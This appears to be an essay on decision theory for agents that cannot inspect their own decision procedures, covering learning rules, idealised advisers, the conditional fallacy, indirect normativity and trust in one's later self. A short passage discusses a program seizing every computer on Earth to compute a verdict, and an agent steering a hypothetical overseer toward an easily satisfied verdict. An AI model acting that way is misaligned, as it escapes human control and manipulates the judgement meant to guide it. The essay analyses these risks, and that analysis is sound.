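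Two such agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time in the copies' dilemma, because both get 2 if they cooperate, which is more than the 1 that each can guarantee itself by defecting. (The payoffs need dividing by 3 to fit between 0 and 1.) In the proof, both players estimate a payoff of, say, 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds without testing anything. In a small share of rounds, one player tests hypotheses that predict more than 1.5 while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" then earns only 1, so its record gets worse with every test.

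This cooperation depends on when the tests take place, since a test against a cooperating partner would have earned a reward of 3. The agents don't cooperate out of fear of retaliation in later rounds, because each aims only at its present reward. The theorem also allows much worse outcomes, such as two agents cooperating in 1% of rounds and defecting in the rest, for an average reward of 1.01 each.

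### No self-model, and no advice about a single choice

The standard uses only the rewards the agent received, not what it would have received had it chosen differently, so the agent needs no probabilities for its own acts and no proofs about its own code. The program that proved that a $10 bill was worth nothing to it could not meet this standard. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 10" would keep predicting a higher reward than the program expected, so the program would have to test it, and would get 10 every time it did.

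The agent also doesn't have to be logically omniscient, meaning certain of everything that follows from what it knows. It can learn about a digit of pi, or its own next act, through experience.

The standard does not constrain any single round, so an agent could choose absurdly in its first million rounds and still meet both conditions. The decisions in the series need not resemble one another, so Paul's button could be the thousandth choice in a long life. But one choice has no effect on an average over infinitely many, and Paul may not survive the test. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best use limited computing power on any problem it might meet, so they ask only that it learn.

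### Putting a value on the unforeseeable

An agent can test only the hypotheses it has, and it may have none about an important part of its own structure. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent who suspects she is missing something but cannot say what.

Their basic agent has credences about which causal model describes the world. She chooses acts, observes some of the results, and updates her credences. If she observes something that all her models rule out, she abandons them for others she had not considered. If she never observes such a thing, she may never discover that her models are wrong. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise without it. The sun rises every day, as their model predicts, so they never skip the ritual and never find out that it makes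 no difference.

The more self-aware agent, whom they call introspectively unaware, has two further numbers. ξ(a) is her credence that act a will lead to something her models cannot explain, and v\* is the value she expects from such a discovery. Writing K(a) for the value of a when no such surprise occurs, including the discounted value of her later choices, her score for an act is

Val\*(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × K(a)

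She also has a rule for changing ξ after each observation. She reaches a steady state when her best act no longer changes her credences or ξ.

Suppose the professor values declining a review at 6 and expects no surprises from it. Accepting is worth 5 by his present models, but he thinks there is a 10% chance that it would reveal something about himself that he cannot now describe. Accepting then scores 0.1v\* + 4.5, so he should accept if v\* is above 15. If declining were worth 9, v\* would have to be above 45. Halpern and colleagues observe that the unknown is attractive only when the familiar options are poor.

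This gives an agent a reason to try acts that might reveal how it works, even if it has no theory of how it works. But the model does not specify where ξ and v\* should come from. A single v\* also has to cover every possible discovery, including harmful ones. Ruth's fear of audiences, for example, got worse when she discovered it.

A hidden structure may also never cause the required surprise. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between left and right and either wins or loses. She is sure that one side wins 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which. In fact both win 50% of the time. If she keeps choosing right, she wins half the time and becomes convinced that left is better. She switches to left, wins half the time again, and eventually switches back. She keeps switching forever, because no single win or loss is impossible on either of her models. The professor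 could similarly fail to detect a habit that only made him somewhat less likely to finish his reviews.

Halpern and colleagues assume that the true causal model stays fixed and that chance events do not depend on what the agent is disposed to do. Death in Damascus violates this assumption unless the agent's policy is one of the model's variables, in which case the agent would need some way to represent its policy.

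The formula rewards the professor for finding out about his habit but does not make his present choice depend on what the habit is. Until he discovers it, ξ and v\* would be the same even if the habit helped him finish his reviews.

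## Taking the advice of a better-informed version of oneself

The professor has to answer the editor today, so he cannot wait for a surprise to reveal his habit. He could ask what he would do if he already knew how he makes decisions, or what that better-informed version of himself would tell him to do. These two questions can have opposite answers.

The philosopher Michael Smith illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he were calm and fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is furious, and if he walks over now, he will hit him.

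*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) uses the example to compare two models. On the exemplar model, the player should do what his rational self would do in his place, so he should walk over. On the advisor model, he should do what his rational self would want him to do given how angry he is, so he should leave the court and calm down.

Suppose a handshake is worth 10, leaving the court is worth 6, and hitting the opponent is worth −100. If the angry player walks over to shake hands, he has a 95% chance of hitting his opponent instead. Let V(x, y) be the expected value if person y sets out to do x.

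V(walk over, calm player) = 10
V(leave, calm player) = 6
V(walk over, angry player) = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5
V(leave, angry player) = 6

The exemplar model uses the first two lines, and the advisor model uses the last two. Both use the same values for handshakes and blows, but the same first step leads to different results for the two men. The actual player should walk over only if his chance of lashing out is below about 3.6%.

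Under the learning rule, an agent does what it would do if it learned the truth about itself. This rule is a form of the exemplar model. The advice rule is a form of the advisor model. It takes the player's lack of self-control as given, as actualists do in the case of Professor Procrastinate.

### What the adviser should hold fixed

The adviser must allow for the player's anger, but should not treat all of a person's desires as fixed. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. An adviser who treated this desire as fixed would tell him to drink.

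Tubert's solution is to distinguish desires that depend on other desires from those that do not. Someone may want to catch the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. The adviser should disregard her desire for the bus if that belief is false, or if she no longer wants to go to the beach but hasn't noticed. If her desire to go to the beach doesn't depend on any other desire, the adviser has to accept it.

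The squash player remains a difficulty, because his wish to hit his opponent may not depend on any other desire either. To predict what he will do, the adviser needs to know about this wish, but it is less clear that satisfying it should count as a benefit to the player. Sorting desires this way also requires knowing how they depend on one another, which an agent often cannot see about itself.

### A bet on not having read one's decision procedure

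Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, found the same mistake in the work of many philosophers, including John Rawls's definition of "good". They analysed a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition, but overlooked that the condition would itself change the fact.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, explains how this affects theories of what is good for a person. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a man's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of everything he could do. But an ignorant person may have an excellent reason to go to the library, even though he would have no desire for more information if he knew everything.

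Hal, the robot who cannot inspect his own state, has never read his decision procedure and knows he hasn't. Someone offers him a $4 ticket that pays $10 if the sentence "Hal has not read his decision procedure" is true. Call that sentence R, and let K be the truth about what the procedure contains.

conditioning rule: 10 × c(R | K) − 4 = 10 × 1 − 4 = $6
learning rule: 10 × c(R | Hal has read K) − 4 = 10 × 0 − 4 = −$4

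Hal should buy the ticket under the conditioning rule but refuse it under the learning rule, because once he had read the procedure the ticket would be worthless. The rules differ because anyone who learns K by reading it also makes it true that he has read it. That makes no difference to a bet on the weather, but it matters here because the ticket pays only if Hal has not read his procedure. If a bookmaker offered the opposite ticket, which pays if Hal *has* read it, Hal would buy it under the learning rule and lose $4.

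In this case, Hal could get the right answer from an ordinary calculation, since he knows he hasn't read the procedure. That calculation is not enough for a second ticket, which costs $1 and pays $10 if "Hal's code contains a bug and Hal does not know that it does" is true. His code does contain a bug, but his credence in the sentence is only 0.05. The ordinary calculation gives 0.5 − 1 = −$0.50, so he refuses. Conditional on what his code contains, the sentence has probability 1 and the ticket's expected net value is $9. But if he read the code, he would know about the bug and the sentence would be false.

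Robertson discusses two terms from David Sobel (not the Sobel of the popcorn example) that help distinguish these cases. A reason is fragile if the actual agent has it but the fully informed version does not. Sobel's example is a food that everyone would be glad to have tasted once but would never want to taste again. A reason is superfragile if nobody can have it and be motivated by it at the same time. Robertson doubts that the reason to taste the food is superfragile, since a person who has never tasted it can know it is worth trying once and try it for that reason.

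Hal's reason to buy the first ticket is fragile but not superfragile, because he can buy it knowing that he hasn't read his procedure. His reason to buy the second seems to be superfragile. Knowing that the sentence is true would make it false, so he can never buy that ticket on the basis of such knowledge. His choice could still be sensitive to the bug, for instance if the bug made him accept long odds.

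### Repairs to the learning rule

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided the fallacy by defining a person's good as what that person would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his actual situation with full information and without errors of reasoning. Smith's adviser model treats reasons to act the same way. Hal's adviser has read the code but knows that the actual Hal hasn't, so it recommends both tickets.

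The advice has to remain hypothetical. If the rule were "do what you would do if a fully informed adviser spoke to you", the original problem would return with a ticket that paid if nobody had ever advised Hal. It would also return with an agent who resents advice, such as a squash player who would stay on the court if anyone told him to leave. The adviser must therefore judge what the agent could do *without* hearing the advice, and set aside the effects of giving it.

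Hal might also imagine reading his code, settling on a choice and then forgetting what he had read. This works for the second ticket, because he would no longer know about the bug, but fails for the first, because he would still have read his decision procedure.

| What Hal asks | First ticket: he has not read his procedure | Second ticket: he has a bug he doesn't know about |
|---|---|---|
| What is best by my present credences? | buys, gains $6 | refuses |
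| What is best by my credences conditional on K? | buys, gains $6 | buys, gains $9 |
| What would I do after reading K? | refuses | refuses |
| What would I choose if I read K and then forgot it? | refuses | buys, gains $9 |
| What would an informed adviser want me to do? | buys, gains $6 | buys, gains $9 |

Robertson suggests another repair when she asks why an adviser must be *fully* informed instead of relevantly informed. An adviser who is ignorant of a subject could still recognise that someone else is too, and recommend the library. Similarly, an adviser who had never seen Hal's code could recommend the first ticket, but to advise him on the second, the adviser has to know about the bug. A fact is relevant if it would change the advice, and it may be impossible to tell which facts would do so without knowing them all. The repair therefore works when the relevant facts are easy to identify,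 but otherwise the adviser may still have to be fully informed.

The conditioning rule, which includes the use of c*, gives the right answer about both tickets and the glass of petrol without an imaginary adviser. The man assigns utilities to outcomes, and conditional on the truth about the glass, drinking from it has a terrible outcome. But the rule takes utilities as given, and someone who is torn between two ways of living, or whose preferences are circular, may have no settled utilities. This is the main reason for wanting an adviser who has thought things through as well as learned the facts.

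### Whether one mind could know enough

In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could be the adviser these theories need. To compare the lives a person could lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends on not having had certain experiences. A monk who has never known luxury may enjoy a plain meal in a way that nobody who remembers many banquets can. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but one mind probably could not then hold all those memories together and compare the lives fairly.

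Rosati also pointed out that people respond to the same facts differently depending on their temperament. Someone changed enough to appreciate everything might become a person whose opinions had no special authority over the original. This problem applies directly to an agent that cannot see how it decides, because the adviser would have to judge a life that includes that inability.

Railton's theory partly answers the objection that a better-informed self would need to have experienced every possible life. In his best-known example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. For Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, and the informed Lonnie's wishes reflect that. Knowing what a dehydrated man should drink doesn't require experience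 of every possible life. The answer is less convincing when someone is choosing between a monastery and a career, because much of what matters then is what each life would be like for her.

### When the order of learning matters

Even an adviser that could take in everything would have to do so in some order. Suppose Mira is choosing between music, medicine and accountancy, which she values at 6, 6 and 3. Vivid experience of a career raises its value to her by 4. But once she values any career at 10, the others excite her less, and experiencing one of them raises its value by only 1.

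| Order of experience | Music | Medicine | Accountancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, medicine, accountancy | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Medicine, music, accountancy | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Accountancy, music, medicine | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Accountancy, medicine, music | 7 | 10 | 7 |

In every row she has had the same three experiences and made no mistake of fact or logic. Yet half of these advisers would tell her to become a musician and half a doctor. The two orders not shown in the table, in which accountancy comes second, also split evenly between the two careers. Ten experiences could occur in 3,628,800 different orders.

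She could let an informed version of herself choose the order. But whether that version loves music or medicine, it will probably be glad it heard about the one it loves first. She could instead use her present preferences, but she may be torn about the order too.

Smith replies that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, the order wouldn't matter in the end. But this assumes that full rationality includes something that would correct the effect of early enthusiasm, and Mira's example shows that knowledge alone does not. Even without convergence, none of her possible advisers would tell her to become an accountant, so she can rule that out and decide between the other two herself.

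Order matters for Mira because experience changes what she wants. It would not matter if she only updated her credences by conditioning, since conditioning on E and then F gives the same result as conditioning on F and then E. The conditioning rule avoids the problem by leaving utilities unchanged, but this also means it cannot help someone whose desires need further thought.

### A verdict defined by a calculation that nobody runs

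One can specify an adviser exactly without producing one. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) attempts this as a way to give an artificial intelligence a goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would identify it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the construction in three steps.

1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
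2. Specify an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good.
3. Let U be whatever utility function it would arrive at.

Nobody runs this calculation. Like the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, U is easy to define but impractical to calculate. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

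Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post from Christiano's blog, applies the idea to acts instead of whole worlds:

U′(a) = how good I would judge act a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected U′. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether EDT or CDT is correct, because the reflecting person can settle that. Like Smith's adviser, this person judges an act for someone else to perform, so the definition can avoid the conditional fallacy if the judgement accounts for what the actual agent knows. The person must also understand the consequences of acts, but according to the post, the reflection only has to be as wise as the agent. If the agent could not foresee that the person would like some remote consequence, that consequence could not guide its choice.

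Soares and Fallenstein agree with Christiano that it is useful to define a decision procedure that could never run, but for the opposite reason. They think someone who cannot state formally what the best decision is probably isn't ready to design methods of finding it. Christiano would leave the better-informed self to work out that formal statement. He concedes that the internal structure of an advanced AI might depend on a particular decision theory, and considers this the best reason to study decision theory now.

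### Estimating an output one cannot compute

An agent can know a good deal about a number it cannot calculate. By the prime number theorem, about one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ of the whole numbers below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is prime. Nobody knows whether the number of these primes is odd or even, so a credence of 0.5 in each is reasonable.

An agent can estimate a person's considered judgement in the same way. Suppose a program manages Mira's affairs and must decide whether to sell her house. Selling is worth 10 if she would approve after centuries of reflection and −30 if she would disapprove, while keeping the house is worth 0. The program has credence 0.8 that she would approve, based on what it knows about her.

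sell now: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

The program could first ask her to think about it for an evening. Suppose her answer would match her considered judgement 90% of the time, whichever way that judgement went. If the program sells only if she says yes, the expected value is

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6

It should therefore ask, unless an evening of her time is worth more than 4.6. An agent can thus act sensibly while uncertain of the verdict, as the post on indirect decision theory requires. It can use ordinary evidence about the verdict, such as how her opinions have changed when she has thought about them longer, and what people like her have concluded.

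The weak point is the 90% figure. The program can check how well an evening's thought predicts what Mira will think after a month, but it can never check how well it predicts what she would think after centuries, because nobody will see the result. The learners that improved by trial and error had rewards to correct them. This program has to extrapolate, and if its method is biased, no later result will reveal the bias.

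A powerful agent raises two other problems. First, certainty about the verdict would raise the expected value to 8, so the program has a reason to spend up to 6 on computing it, and a program with more at stake might try to use every computer on Earth. But U′ applies to that act as well, and Mira would presumably condemn it, so the program will hold back if it is good enough at predicting her judgement of its research methods. Second, if the definition let the hypothetical person listen to the agent, the agent could steer her towards a verdict that was easy to satisfy. A definition that gave her no contact with the agent would prevent this, but then she couldn't ask it about the situation she was judging.

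### An adviser who knows less

A better-informed adviser does not always give better advice. In the coin toss that illustrated updateless decision theory, an adviser who knew that the coin had landed heads would tell the agent not to pay the $100. An adviser who did not know how the coin had landed would tell it to pay, because agents who would pay do better on average.

Vladimir Nesov, who devised this coin toss and the rule of playing chicken with the universe, suggests that an agent should treat such choices as decisions about whose policy to follow. An agent that ignores what it knows in effect becomes a more ignorant agent, and it can ask which ignorant agent to become. Nesov's agent chooses an adviser by traits such as what the adviser knows and values, without first looking at the adviser's policy. If the agent looked first and kept only the advice that seemed good after heads, it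 would refuse to pay, and the predictor would have no reason to reward it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give an example that shows how much the adviser should know. The predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives it $100 if the coin lands tails and the agent would have paid after heads. The coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent first sees some demonstration tosses. If there are 20 of these and all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 21/22.

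In one version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these 20 heads. Paying then has an expected value of 1/22 × 100 − 21/22 × 10 = −$5, so the agent should refuse. In the other version, the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible series of demonstration tosses, and the agent should pay regardless of which series it has seen. The right adviser for the first version has seen the demonstrations but not the final toss, and the right adviser for the second has seen neither.

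An adviser may also represent what several agents have in common. In the copies' dilemma, a light in one room could lead two copies of a program to reason differently. If both follow an adviser who knows only what they both know, the light doesn't affect their choices, and the adviser can compare a payoff of 2 each if both cooperate with 1 each if both defect. Nesov allows that a moral principle could serve as such an adviser, provided it takes the form of an agent with a policy.

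An adviser who knows too little may be unable to work out any policy, and the original agent's preferences may not even make sense given how little the adviser knows. Demski and colleagues raise a similar worry about agents with limited computing power. Before such an agent has had time to think, its beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to follow what it would have decided then.

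### When to trust a version of oneself one cannot follow

Nesov's agent commits itself before seeing the advice. Someone who consults a much more intelligent version of herself may be in the same position even after seeing the advice, because she cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times.

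Suppose Hal can decide tonight which of two roads to take tomorrow, or wait and let his later self choose. One road will be open and the other closed. Taking the open road is worth 10, and taking the closed one is worth 0. Tonight he is 60% sure that the northern road will be open, so committing to it has an expected value of 6. Tomorrow he will have traffic data that he could not understand tonight. If his later self will choose correctly with probability t, waiting has an expected value of 10t. He should wait if t is above 0.6, and he can estimate t from past journeys without understanding how his later self reads the data.

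His later self may also want different things. Suppose its goals will have changed with probability d, and that it will then do something worth −20 to him. With t at 0.9, leaving the choice open is worth 9(1 − d) − 20d, which is more than 6 only if d is below about 0.10. A 40% chance that his later self would choose the wrong road would leave him indifferent, but he can tolerate only about a 10% chance that its goals have changed. Past journeys may not help him estimate d, since an agent with different goals might take the same roads until the stakes were higher.

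Shared goals and better information are still not enough to make advice worth taking. Soares and Fallenstein describe an EDT agent that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal will happen. The researcher then writes a message that demands $100 million and explains the scheme, but sends it only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

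When the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. But an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse has an expected loss of $0.6 million. Before any message arrives, the agent would therefore like to make its later self refuse. So the earlier self has good reason not to trust the later self, even though the later self knows more, wants the same things and follows the same theory.

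Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory because it is meant to remove such conflicts. But an updateless agent that chooses one response at a time may still fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to pressing green on the other occasion, its expected payoff is $10g for green and $5(1 − g) for red. At g = 0.2 it presses red, although it would prefer to rewrite itself to press green both times.

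The main theorem gives conditions under which the agent has no reason to rewrite its later choices. The argument has four steps.

1. Forcing the later self to do x is worth no more than if the later self did x anyway.
2. No x is worth more than the best act available to the later self.
3. The agent expects its later self's choice, whatever it is, to be as good as the best act, because it knows that its later self will choose by the same rule.
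4. So the agent gains nothing by forcing the choice.

The agent need not know what its later self will do. Demski and colleagues, following earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, regard this as essential, because an agent that could predict every later choice would not need to trust anyone. The first step assumes that the world responds only to what the agent does, and that the agent is not penalized for leaving itself unmodified. The third step also assumes that the two selves have no coordination problem like the one with the buttons. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single response and do not lead to further modifications.

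Demski and colleagues say that the third step assumes too much, because it requires the agent to estimate the value of the best act at least as highly as it would if it knew which act that was. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. Hal's estimate of t is less demanding, but it can be wrong, and an agent that underestimates its later self may interfere when it should not.

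The third step also requires the agent to know which rule its later self will follow, and an agent that cannot read its own decision procedure may not know this. Hal's builder could tell him which rule she installed, but his trust in his later self would then depend on his trust in her.
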